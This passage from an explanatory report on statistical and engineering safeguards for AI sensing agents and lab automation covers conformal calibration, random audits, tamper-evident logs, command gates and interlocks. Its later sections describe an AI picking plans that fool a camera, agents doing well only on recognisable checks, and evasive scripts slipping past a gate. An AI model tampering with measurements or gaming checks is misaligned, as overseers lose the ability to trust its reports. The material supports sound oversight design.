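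| Learned policy that receives the error margin as an input | 25.0 s | 32.1 m/s |
| Switching rule | 37.8 s | 23.9 m/s |

Much of the switching rule's advantage came from driving slowly. The learned policy had the same information about uncertainty but used it less effectively, so giving an agent a good error band doesn't ensure the agent will use it well. Huang and colleagues also tested their approach on a real four-legged robot, which adjusted its speed to improve its vision-based estimates of its own position.

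Limiting the long-run average of mistakes is a reasonable goal when the agent can recover from them. It is less useful for a drone near a school, where a thousand safe flights would not make up for one serious crash.

### Limiting departures from a trusted policy

The town may already trust a policy, such as a survey routine it has run for a year with few incidents. Prinster and colleagues use data from such a policy to decide how far an agent can depart from it.

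They build on conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. It extends conformal prediction from misses to other bounded losses. Suppose the town can set how far the drone stays from buildings and wants at most 5 percent of flights to come too close. It has records of 99 flights and works out how many would have come too close at each setting. It then counts the next flight as too close, since that is the worst case. To keep the total to at most 5 in 100, it picks the smallest distance at which no more than 4 of the 99 recorded flights would have come too close.

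The usual proof requires that more caution never increases the loss. This need not be true when the town is choosing a policy. A site behind the bus depot is equally dangerous under every policy, and policies differ only in how often they send the drone there. Prinster and colleagues therefore control those probabilities directly. They compare each action's probability under the new policy, π_t, with its probability under the trusted one, π₀, and cap the ratio at β:

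new probability of action a ∝ min(π_t(a), β × π₀(a))

In this invented example, the cap is 2:

| Site | Trusted policy | New policy | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Roadside | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| Depot | 5% | 60% | 20% |

The new policy picks the depot 60 percent of the time, 12 times as often as the trusted policy, which picks it 5 percent of the time. The cap reduces the 60 percent to twice the trusted policy's rate, or 10 percent. The three values then add up to only 50 percent, so each one is doubled to bring the total to 100 percent.

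The agent can follow the capped policy by rejection sampling, without anyone calculating that total. It draws a site from the new policy, and software accepts the draw with probability β × π₀/π_t, or always if this exceeds 1. After a rejection, the agent draws again. In this example, the software accepts every draw of the park or roadside and accepts each draw of the depot with probability 1/6. The method also works when there are too many actions to list, as with a language model that writes out its commands. However, the software must compute each proposed action's probability under both policies.

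The method chooses β, and therefore the policy, as part of calibration. It starts with a cap so low that the capped policy is the trusted policy, then raises the cap in steps. At each step, it reweights the past outcomes by how much more or less often the capped policy would have chosen those actions. It then adds the worst possible loss for the next action, suitably weighted, and checks whether the weighted average is within the user's tolerance. It stops at the first cap that fails this check and uses the previous one.

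The guarantee still has a small extra term, because the cap depends on the calibration data:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s

Here α is the tolerated loss, B is the largest possible loss, and s is the average relative change in the cap when someone replaces one calibration case. If α is 0.1, B is 1 and s is 0.02, the expected loss is at most 0.118.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning with data on robot arms, airfoil noise and health care use. They marked some cases as forbidden and set the tolerance at 20 percent. The method kept violations at that level while the model's error fell, and the model was sometimes more accurate than one trained without the restriction.

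They also trained a small language model to propose sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 percent of the proposals soon broke the test's rules. Controlled versions with tolerances above 60 percent performed slightly better, probably because they wasted fewer trials. A tolerance that high makes sense only when a violation does no more harm than a failed trial. None of the experiments used a physical instrument.

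The method assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the situations the agent meets and the results of its actions follow the same pattern as before. If scaffolding goes up beside the depot, the records from the trusted policy understate the danger there, and reweighting can't correct them. The guarantee is an average over situations and calibration data, so it doesn't certify a particular flight. It also requires exact weights, which are impractical to compute. Prinster and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments.

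### When the margin changes the behavior it came from

Robots often keep a safety margin to allow for errors in their model of how they move. Conformal prediction can set this margin from test runs, but the new margin changes how the robot moves, which can change the model's errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this circular dependence makes a safe system unsafe.

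A vehicle moves along a line and must keep its position x at or above 0. The controller's model has the direction of the steering command u backwards:

speed according to the model = u

true speed = −(1 + x)u

For calibration, the vehicle starts at random positions between 0 and 1 and receives the constant command −0.3 for two time units. Its true speed is positive, so it moves away from the boundary and every run is safe. In 90 percent of runs, the model's speed never differs from the true speed by more than 1.34, so an engineer adopts 1.34 as the safety margin.

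The controller must now issue a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. According to the model, this keeps the vehicle safe even if the predicted speed is wrong by 1.34. But a positive command actually drives the vehicle toward the boundary. From x = 0.5, the command is 1.09 and the true speed is −1.63, and the vehicle crosses the boundary in about a third of a second. It also crosses within the two seconds from every other starting point. The model's error exceeds 1.34 in every run, so coverage drops from 90 percent to zero, although the vehicle, the model and the starting positions have not changed.

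Few engineers would deploy a model with its steering reversed, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it proves that calibrating once and then using the margin can fail completely.

In an earlier paper, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, had proposed a repair for a car that plans its route around a pedestrian. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so a change in the car's plan changes the error in the predicted path. The car starts with a wide margin that is known to be safe and makes many runs with it. These show what margin, q, would have been enough under the current plan. Because a smaller margin will change the plan and therefore the pedestrian's behavior, the next margin includes an allowance for the change:

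next margin ≥ q + κ × |next margin − current margin|

The sensitivity κ is an upper limit on how much the prediction errors can grow per unit of change in the margin. If the current margin is 2 meters, q is 1 meter and κ is 0.3, the smallest permitted new margin is (1 + 0.3 × 2)/1.3 = 1.23 meters. After more runs with this margin, the car can change it again by a limited amount. The researchers proved that the margins settle close to a stable value if κ is below one third and there are enough runs.

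In simulations with 1,000 runs per round and a 90 percent coverage target, the repaired method stayed on target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 meters. A simpler method recalibrated in each round without the allowance, and its coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds before recovering.

Low coverage did not always lead to accidents. In the 2026 paper, the researchers simulated a vehicle in a maze with 17 obstacles and again aimed for 90 percent coverage. They got 66.8 percent when they calibrated once, 87.2 percent when they recalibrated without the allowance, and 99.8 percent with the repair. The vehicle stayed safe in every run under all three methods because it had enough clearance even when the guarantee was lost, so an accident count would not have shown a difference between them.

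The guarantee applies to each round separately. In the car simulation, at least 90 percent of the next runs should be safe, with 95 percent confidence that the calibration data were not misleading. Over 20 rounds, the 5 percent chances of misleading data add up to 100 percent. The theory therefore does not guarantee that every round met its target, although every simulated round did.

The method also needs a safe starting margin, a valid value for κ, and many runs under the same conditions. A robot in a warehouse could repeat a route 1,000 times, but a town can't repeat an air survey under the same morning's conditions. The theoretical value of κ can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Users can estimate κ from data instead, but this lowers the confidence further.

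*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the repair to teams of robots, including teams that track a moving target with their sensors. In one example, at least four of five robots must keep the target inside their stated error regions throughout a mission. Robots on the same mission share information and affect one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore counts each mission as one calibration case for each type of robot, so 20 missions with five identical robots provide 20 cases instead of 100. If no permitted margin satisfies the conditions, the team returns to its wide starting margin. Calibration requires the target's true position, so someone must have tracked it independently.

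### SafeOpt and the smoothness bound

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, has a stronger guarantee. With high probability, every action it takes during a search is safe. It is a safe Bayesian optimization method, which means it looks for a system's best setting while avoiding dangerous ones.

The algorithm starts with a small set of settings known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, including untried ones, and uses these to calculate confidence limits. It adds a new setting to the safe set if the limits at a nearby setting, together with a bound on how quickly the result can change, rule out its crossing the danger threshold. Within the safe set, it tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might help enlarge the set.

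Suppose the drone gets clearer readings of a generator's exhaust as it descends, but air above 50°C would damage its sensor. (These numbers are invented.) At a height of 10 meters, the upper confidence limit for the temperature is 32°C. If the temperature can rise by at most 3 degrees per meter, the drone can safely descend (50 − 32)/3 = 6 meters. But if the temperature can rise by 6 degrees per meter close to the exhaust, the air could reach 68°C by the end of that descent.

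The drone can't find this out safely, because no number of readings above 10 meters can rule out a steep rise below, even if they all show a gentle slope. So the bound has to come from knowledge of the exhaust.

SafeOpt's confidence limits depend on a second bound, on the norm of the unknown function. The norm measures how complex the function is in the mathematical space associated with the Gaussian process. Christian Fiedler and colleagues argued in 2024 that this bound is a central obstacle to using such algorithms in practice. An engineer may have some idea of how fast a temperature can rise, but the norm has no comparable physical meaning. Fiedler and colleagues also found that practical implementations usually replace the theoretical confidence limits with rules of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee.

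Fiedler and colleagues responded with a version that relies only on bounds on the slope and the measurement noise. These are easier to relate to physical knowledge, but users still have to know them. Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues proposed estimating the norm from data as the search proceeds, instead of guessing it. This estimate still requires assumptions about how the function behaves where nobody has measured it.

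The proof by Prinster and colleagues requires smoothness only in how the agent's policy responds to the cap, not in the environment, and the capping formula ensures that the policy's response is smooth. In return, the user must accept a tolerated rate of violations, whereas SafeOpt aims for none, and must assume that the environment is stationary.

Other methods that allow the policy to change also rely on smoothness. Wang and colleagues divide the situations a vehicle might meet into regions and calibrate a separate error band for each, much like the separate bands for calm sites and plumes. They assume a limit on how much the distribution of errors can change within a region. If the limit is 4 percentage points, a 94 percent band from the calibration data gives at least 90 percent coverage. In simulations with pedestrians, their controller succeeded in more than 99.5 percent of runs. The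 guarantee depends on knowing the limit. Smaller regions lower the limit but leave fewer calibration cases in each.

For a sensing agent, the choice between these methods depends largely on what its users know before it starts. If the town doesn't trust its slope bound for the exhaust, it can use a larger one, which keeps the drone farther away, or add a temperature interlock that doesn't depend on the bound.

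| Method | What the theory guarantees | Over what period | What users must know or have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | The share of misses is close to the target | A long run of steps; any one stretch can be bad | The true value after every step |
| Conformal decision theory | The average loss is at most slightly above the tolerance | A long run of decisions | The loss after every decision, and a setting that is cautious enough |
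| Conformal policy control | The expected loss is within the tolerance plus a small term | The next action, averaged over situations and calibration data | A trusted policy with records, the probability of each action, and a stationary environment |
| Limited, repeated policy updates | At least the target share of runs is safe, with stated confidence | Each round of runs separately | A safe starting margin, repeatable conditions, and a limit on how errors respond to a new margin |
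| SafeOpt | Every action is safe, with high probability | The whole search | Safe starting settings, and valid bounds on smoothness and noise |

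## Random re-measurement and records the agent cannot change

The guarantees described so far depend on things the town may not know, such as the agent's policy or how much the sensor has drifted. Re-measuring a random sample of the agent's work avoids most of these assumptions. The town must control the random draw and have a reference instrument it can trust, but it doesn't need to trust the agent's error bands.

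### The average of a survey that hunts for peaks

Suppose the pollution level is 50 at 10 percent of the sites around the school and 10 at the rest, so the true mean is 14. An agent looking for the worst air makes 80 percent of its visits to the more polluted sites. Its readings average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42, three times the true mean, even though every reading is correct.

If the town knows how likely the agent was to visit each kind of site, it can correct the average by reweighting the readings, much as it reweighted the calibration cases. Each weight is now the site type's share of the neighborhood divided by its share of the visits. That is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for high sites and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for low ones:

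0.8 × 0.125 × 50 + 0.2 × 4.5 × 10 = 14

The weights cannot correct for sites the agent had no chance of choosing. Suppose the sites it chooses from make up only 95 percent of the neighborhood. The other 5 percent is on the canal side, where generators push readings to 90 and the agent never goes. The weighted mean is still 14, but the true mean is 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 90 = 17.8. The town can prevent this by picking the site for one flight in ten by lottery from all sites. Every site then has a chance of being chosen, and no weight can exceed 10.

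Statisticians who make maps from scattered measurements call the problem preferential sampling. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, define it as statistical dependence between where people measure and the values they want to map. To show its effect, they simulated maps with a mean of 4, measured each at 100 points, and used a standard interpolation method to predict the value at one fixed location. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals.

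| Placement of the points | Average error (bias) | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Clustered, regardless of the values | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Clustered where values are high | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.39 to 1.62 |

Clustering alone made the predictions less precise but did not bias them. The predictions were biased only when points were more likely to be placed where values were higher. In that design, a place one unit above average was about seven times as likely to get a point as an average place.

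Diggle and colleagues then studied lead pollution in Galicia, in northern Spain, as measured in moss. In 1997 surveyors had sampled 63 places, mostly where they expected lead levels to change sharply. In 2000 they sampled 132 places on a nearly regular grid. A model fitted to both surveys indicated that the first had favored places with less lead, which was unexpected because the heavily sampled north is more industrial. Allowing for this bias raised the highest predicted concentration on the 1997 map from 6.0 to 7.7 micrograms per gram.

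This result depended on letting the average lead level differ between the two years. If the researchers had assumed it stayed the same, they would have concluded that the 1997 survey favored places with more lead. With the 1997 data alone, they could not reliably estimate this preference. A town with only the agent's survey would have the same problem, and a small regular or random survey would help it more than a more sophisticated model.

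If the agent chooses sites using only its recorded readings, a correct statistical model fitted to all those readings needs no further correction, because it already includes everything that influenced the choice. This isn't true if the agent also reacted to something it didn't record, such as smoke in a camera image.

Some conclusions are safe even without a correction. *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that under a broad version of the Galicia model, an ordinary regression that ignores the preference biases only the estimate of the overall level. The town could therefore trust the estimated effect of traffic on pollution but not the estimated average. The proof assumes that pollution and the density of sampling points follow particular random patterns, which an agent's choices may not match.

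### How many checks are enough

Suppose the town draws 300 of the agent's reports at random, compares each with a reference measurement and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. The town can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

With no errors in n checks, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free checks. One error in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent. Calculating these limits doesn't require knowing how the agent works or how pollution behaves.

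The calculation does have conditions:

- The town must decide beforehand what counts as an error and how many checks to make.
- It can't drop a check because the reference van got stuck in traffic, since sites that are hard to reach may also be hard to measure.
- The limit applies to the reports from which the town drew its sample, so a new model version or a new neighborhood needs a new sample.

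A clean audit is also weak evidence that there are no rare faults. If one report in 1,000 is disastrously wrong, 300 random checks have a 74 percent chance of finding none of the wrong reports.

The agent must also be unable to tell which cases the town will check. Air pollution monitoring in the US shows the risk of predictable checks. Under the Clean Air Act, some monitors run only one day in six, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that air quality in areas with these monitors was significantly worse on unmonitored days.

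Operators can also influence which days produce data. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether monitors shut down more often when local governments forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas.

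An AI agent can produce the same pattern without a motive. If its developers keep adjusting it to do well on checked cases, and those cases are recognizably different from the rest, its performance may improve only on the checked ones. The town can avoid this with a solid sample by holding the lottery after the agent has filed its report. For air, the town has to send a reference instrument while the drone is still hovering, without giving the agent any sign of it.

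Who chooses the checker matters too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors under this system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The equivalent for a sensing agent is to let neither the agent nor the company that sells it choose the checks.

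### Correcting many labels with a few checks

Random checks can also correct the agent's results. Suppose the agent labels 10,000 site visits as above or below the alert level, and 30 percent of the labels are "above". People check 200 randomly chosen visits and find 14 false alarms and 4 missed cases. The labels therefore overstate the true share by an estimated (14 − 4)/200, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 25 percent.

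Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For an average, with N labels and n checks, it is:

estimate = average of the N labels − average of (label − truth) over the n checks

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (label − truth)/n + variance of the labels/N)

The margin gives a 95 percent confidence interval. In the example it is

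1.96 × √(0.0875/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.042

so the interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.29. Without the agent's labels, the 200 checks would give a margin of 0.060, and it would take about 410 checks to reach 0.042. Treating the agent's labels as the truth would give 0.30 with a margin of only 0.009, which is precise but wrong.

The formula for the average is an old one from survey statistics, called the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and tested it on real data. They needed 21 trusted labels to show that the Amazon had lost forest when they used satellite-based predictions, and 35 when they didn't. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with predictions and 449 without them. Intervals that treated the predictions as true missed the correct value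 in both cases.

The method works with any predictor, even a poor one, but in the basic version a very poor predictor can make the margin wider than it would be with the checks alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on the predictions. With a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based only on the checks.

The corrected figure is an average, so it doesn't show which of the other 9,800 labels are wrong. It also covers only the visits the agent made. If the agent sought out high readings, the share of the neighborhood above the alert level could be much lower than the 25 percent estimated for its visits.

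### Crop maps checked from the roadside

*Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second limit in crop maps, which software makes from satellite data and governments use to estimate harvests and monitor food security. Field teams check the maps on the ground but tend to visit places that are easy to reach. The study combined prediction-powered inference with weights that give more influence to labels from under-sampled conditions. People chose the sites here, but the statistical problem is the same when an agent chooses them.

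The researchers first tested the method in five European regions where farmers' declarations give the crop on every declared parcel. They drew 1,000 labels at a time using rules that imitate field practice, such as skipping small parcels or staying in one pilot area. They scored the maps by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each crop class equally. The usual check, training on some of the labels and testing on the rest, overstated the score by up to 0.20.

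A common remedy is to take the test labels from different blocks of land than the training labels. In the worst case, this still overstated the score by 0.18 on average. The weighted method reduced the largest average error to 0.07. Most of the gain came from the weights, since a simpler method using the same weights did almost as well.

The stated uncertainty was still too small. The method's 95 percent intervals contained the true score in 89 percent of runs, and in 85 percent under the most damaging sampling rules. Even with the true sampling probabilities, which real field teams would not know, the intervals contained the true score in only 90 percent of all runs.

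Zaytar and colleagues then applied the method to 2,478 labels a team in Kenya collected from the road with helmet-mounted cameras. The estimated score fell from 0.93 to 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The interval is wide because a few labels carried most of the weight. Tree cover makes up 44 percent of the region, but few of the labels came from it. The effective sample size was 20, so by that measure 100 labels from randomly drawn places would have been more informative than all 2,478 from the roadside.

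### Is the reference measurement independent?

All these calculations assume that the reference measurement is correct, but it may be wrong for the same reason as the agent's reading. If the town calibrated both instruments against the same faulty standard, both will give the same wrong value. A second sensor on the drone may be exposed to the same damp as the first. If the agent processes the reference data or decides which measurements to discard, the check again depends partly on the agent.

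Independence also requires records that the agent can't change. The first step is to keep the raw readings as well as the agent's interpretation of them. Outside chemists were able to challenge the new materials reported by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, because its team had published X-ray data they could re-analyze.

The second step is to show that the records are genuine. An instrument can digitally sign each reading with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm which instrument produced the reading and that nobody has altered it since. An append-only log accepts new entries but makes changes to old ones detectable. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering or deleting an entry causes a mismatch. Someone outside the agent's control must keep a copy of the latest code to compare with the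 log later.

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with this problem, because their instruments sit for months inside facilities run by the people they are inspecting. At one count, the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, had installed more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals on material and equipment. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a review of the field, says inspectors must be able to recognize falsified data, so physical tampering with the devices must also be detectable.

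Some newer seals sign their own event logs. Spigolon, Sachy and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Gateways Enhanced with Blockchain-Derived Techniques*, note that these signatures verify the data's origin and its integrity during transmission. They propose a gateway that also stores the logs in append-only form, so that later alterations can be detected. The reliability of the signatures depends on how well the secret keys are protected, and Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, treat managing those keys as a separate problem.

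Cryptography doesn't make a measurement correct. The drone's damp sensor would sign its false reading of 58 just as it would sign a true one. Work at Sandia National Laboratories on unattended measurements of spent nuclear fuel therefore also covers tamper indication, supporting instruments and regular reports on the measuring instrument's condition.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
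|---|---|---|
| Raw readings kept with the report | A wrong interpretation | A wrong reading |
| Signature made inside the instrument | A reading that someone altered afterwards | A faulty or misplaced sensor |
| Append-only log | Altered or deleted entries | Readings that never reached the log |
| Tamper-indicating housing | Physical interference with the instrument | Unusual conditions outside the housing |
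| Independent reference measurement | A wrong reading, whatever the cause | Errors that both instruments share |

### When the agent can affect the sensor

A sensing agent may be able to influence the instrument that people use to judge it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and people judge its plans by predicted camera footage. Some plans could lead to footage of a safe diamond when the diamond is gone. If the AI searches for plans that look good on camera, it may select one of these.

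More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat them all. They asked instead how to train the AI to report what it knows about the diamond. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But in those cases, an AI that reports what it knows would give the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers would differ only when the footage is misleading.

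*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this. Training that uses only feedback on an agent's behavior cannot guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't estimate how often such training would fail.

One of their examples shows why an independent reference still helps. An AI answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge is jammed and always shows "no wind". If people check its answers against a different station, a capable agent does better by ignoring the gauge and estimating the wind from other evidence. Checking against the same station would reward it for repeating the error. The town can measure the air near a school for itself, at least at a random sample of sites, which it cannot do for the knowledge inside an AI.

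Other researchers have tried to detect misleading measurements after the fact. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text-based datasets, including a simulated vault, stories about AI business plans and short computer programs. Each case came with several yes-or-no measurements of whether a desired outcome had occurred. The measurements always matched the truth in trusted cases, but in untrusted cases they sometimes all indicated success when the outcome had not occurred. Detectors had to separate real successes from false ones without seeing the true answers for the untrusted cases.

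One approach was to train a detector on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong. It performed best on the business stories but was far from perfect. On the computer programs, none of the new techniques came close to a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers created the false successes themselves and used language models that are small by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

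Later work also had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual patterns inside models that behave differently under certain conditions. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the techniques might suit low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before high-stakes use.

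Checks on physical sensors can also look for effects on other measurements. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes real changes in a system, which can affect other quantities that depend on them, from false readouts, which affect only the reading itself. If pollution at the junction really jumps, readings downwind should rise soon afterwards. If the jump comes from damp in the drone's sensor, the downwind readings should stay the same.

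This comparison requires knowing which quantities depend on which, and it can fail if one fault affects several instruments. The town also learns little from it if the agent controls all the instruments. The old recorder on the lamp post is useful because the agent cannot move it or write to its log.

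## Checks on commands before they reach an instrument

A reference measurement can reveal a bad reading after the flight, but a command that would send the drone near the hospital helipad has to be stopped before the drone receives it. Several systems described in 2026 do this in much the same way, using a command gate, which is software outside the agent that accepts or refuses each command the agent proposes. The gate contains no AI model and is deterministic, so the same command under the same settings always gets the same result. It can establish that a command stays within set limits, but not that the limits are right or that the measurement is worth making.

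*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. However capable the agent is, it can move hardware only if its commands pass checks it doesn't control.

### A gate in a trapped-ion laboratory

Physicists at Duke University hold single charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields and control them with lasers. The equipment needs constant recalibration. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, gave this job to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent writes new control programs instead of choosing from a menu, so nobody can approve them all in advance. Each one goes through these steps:

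1. The agent sends its script to the gate, not to the equipment.
2. The gate screens the text of the script for a list of forbidden operations.
3. It runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator replaces each device with a software model and records every operation the script would have performed.
4. It compares each operation, such as a voltage or a laser setting, with limits that the laboratory's staff have set for that device.
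5. If everything is within limits, the gate issues an authorization that works once and only for that exact script. If any value is over a limit, it blocks the script.

The gate refuses by default, so a script goes to a person if it uses a device with no listed limits or if the simulation is inconclusive. An edited script needs a new authorization, even if only one number has changed. When the agent resubmits an identical script, the gate reuses the earlier result instead of running the simulation again. The gate doesn't detect changes to the limits, so staff who tighten one must delete the old approvals by hand.

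Some actions always need human approval. These include switching off the field that holds the ions, because that would lose all of them, and sending any command to an instrument that the simulator doesn't cover. The agent cannot operate the most hazardous equipment. The gate refuses every script that operates the valve for letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent.

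Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gate blocks ordinary work. It approved all 631 of the realistic calibration scripts they gave it. If these were a random sample of a laboratory's scripts, the rate of false refusals would be below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the researchers assembled the scripts for the test, so the rate in daily use could be higher. They attribute the result to the gate being deterministic, but its limits also matter, because a deterministic gate with a limit set too low would refuse the same good script every time.

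Under deliberate attack, the gate refused every command above a configured limit, but some evasive scripts got through. Its designers claim only that it protects against an agent's mistakes.

### Code that reacts to a measurement

The simulator has no atoms to measure, so it always returns zero when a script reads the detector's photon count. This is a serious problem if the script's next operation depends on the count, but not if the operations are fixed beforehand, as when the script steps a laser through 50 frequencies and stores the count at each.

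Suppose the town's drone had a similar gate, and its agent wrote an instruction to descend 5 meters if the reading is above 50 and otherwise go on to the next site. In the simulated run the reading is zero, so the drone goes on to the next site and the gate never checks a descent against the minimum height. In the real flight the reading is 58, so the drone descends.

The gate could simulate both outcomes, but each further two-outcome measurement doubles the number of possible paths, so ten measurements give 1,024 and 30 give more than a billion. An instruction to keep descending until the reading stops rising has no fixed number of paths, and no general method can determine in advance whether such a loop will end. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements. The text screen rejects scripts that it recognizes as measurement-dependent.

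None of the calibrations in their paper needed code of this kind. But the main reason to use a sensing agent instead of a fixed recorder is that it can let one reading decide the next measurement. The Duke agent can still adapt between scripts by running one, studying the results and writing another, which the gate also checks. That is fast enough for routine calibration but far too slow for operations that must follow a measurement within nanoseconds. A drone that waited for a new approval after every reading might lose track of a drifting plume.

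### Interlocks

An interlock can also enforce the limits while the equipment is running. It is a hardware or low-level software lock that makes a dangerous state impossible, whatever anyone commands. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an elevator whose doors can't open while it is moving. An interlock doesn't have to predict which path a program will take, because it acts on each command as it arrives.

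In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) relied on interlocks in a machine that coats mirrors with layers about a nanometer thick. An agent wrote the recipes, which set how long the machine deposits each material. The machine's control software gives every agent a key with one of three access levels. The lowest level only lets an agent inspect the machine. The middle level, which this agent had, also lets it check, upload, start and abort recipes. Only the highest level lets an agent command a device directly.

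The control software checks the key again at every command and applies the same interlocks to the agent's commands as to the operators' on-screen buttons. Unlike the Duke gate, it issues no separate authorization for each operation. Penkov owns the company that sells the software, and according to the paper, nobody has deliberately tried to break the software's protections.

Even a permitted command may not take effect. The control software reports success as soon as it accepts a command, before the device acts. In one case, it accepted a wrongly formatted command and then discarded it without a log entry, so the sender believed that a power supply was on when it was off. Penkov and colleagues conclude that an agent must read the device's state after each command, but this check can also fail. In the first run, the power supplies delivered no voltage and their readout had stopped updating,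 so the agent couldn't tell that the coating process had never started.

### Instruments with several users

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw similar advice from the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. They recommend treating the agent as a "fallible operator" and, wherever possible, setting limits on travel, speed and exposure in the instrument's firmware or control layer, where a change to the agent's software can't remove them. They also suggest a dedicated gateway that lets an agent read selected channels but write only to those its task requires. A person should confirm any irreversible action.

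At a shared facility, several people and programs may try to command the same instrument. One interface at the Advanced Photon Source sends an agent's commands to software that performs one operation at a time, so it rejects a command to move a motor during a scan. But the software can't block commands that bypass it, such as when an operator moves the motor by hand or another program connects to the motor directly. Du and colleagues therefore want a common lock as close to the hardware as possible, at a point that all users share.

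The same interface has no human approval step. Its developers left approval to the program that runs the agent, to avoid inconsistent rules in different places. If that program has no approval step either, the agent can move hardware without human review.

The facility's particle accelerator is harder to divide up, since every experiment depends on it and its control system has a few million channels. Agents there mostly read data. Where they can write, the software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and the limit set for each channel. Du and colleagues base their advice on experience with these systems and don't report how many accidents the checks have prevented.

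### Run-time assurance

A fixed limit may not be enough for equipment that moves, because the safety of a command can depend on the situation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour. No command can prevent a crash at that point, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

Suppose the drone is 20 meters from a wall and can brake at 4 meters per second squared. (These numbers are invented.) The highest speed from which it can still stop is

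√(2 × 4 × 20) = 12.6 meters per second

A gate with a fixed speed limit of 15 would accept a command for the drone to approach the wall at 14, and the drone would hit the wall.

Run-time assurance is an older engineering method for avoiding such situations. A monitor watches the system and hands control to a simple backup when the main controller, which can be an AI or a person, is about to make a safe recovery impossible. In May 2016, the student pilot of an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system leveled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

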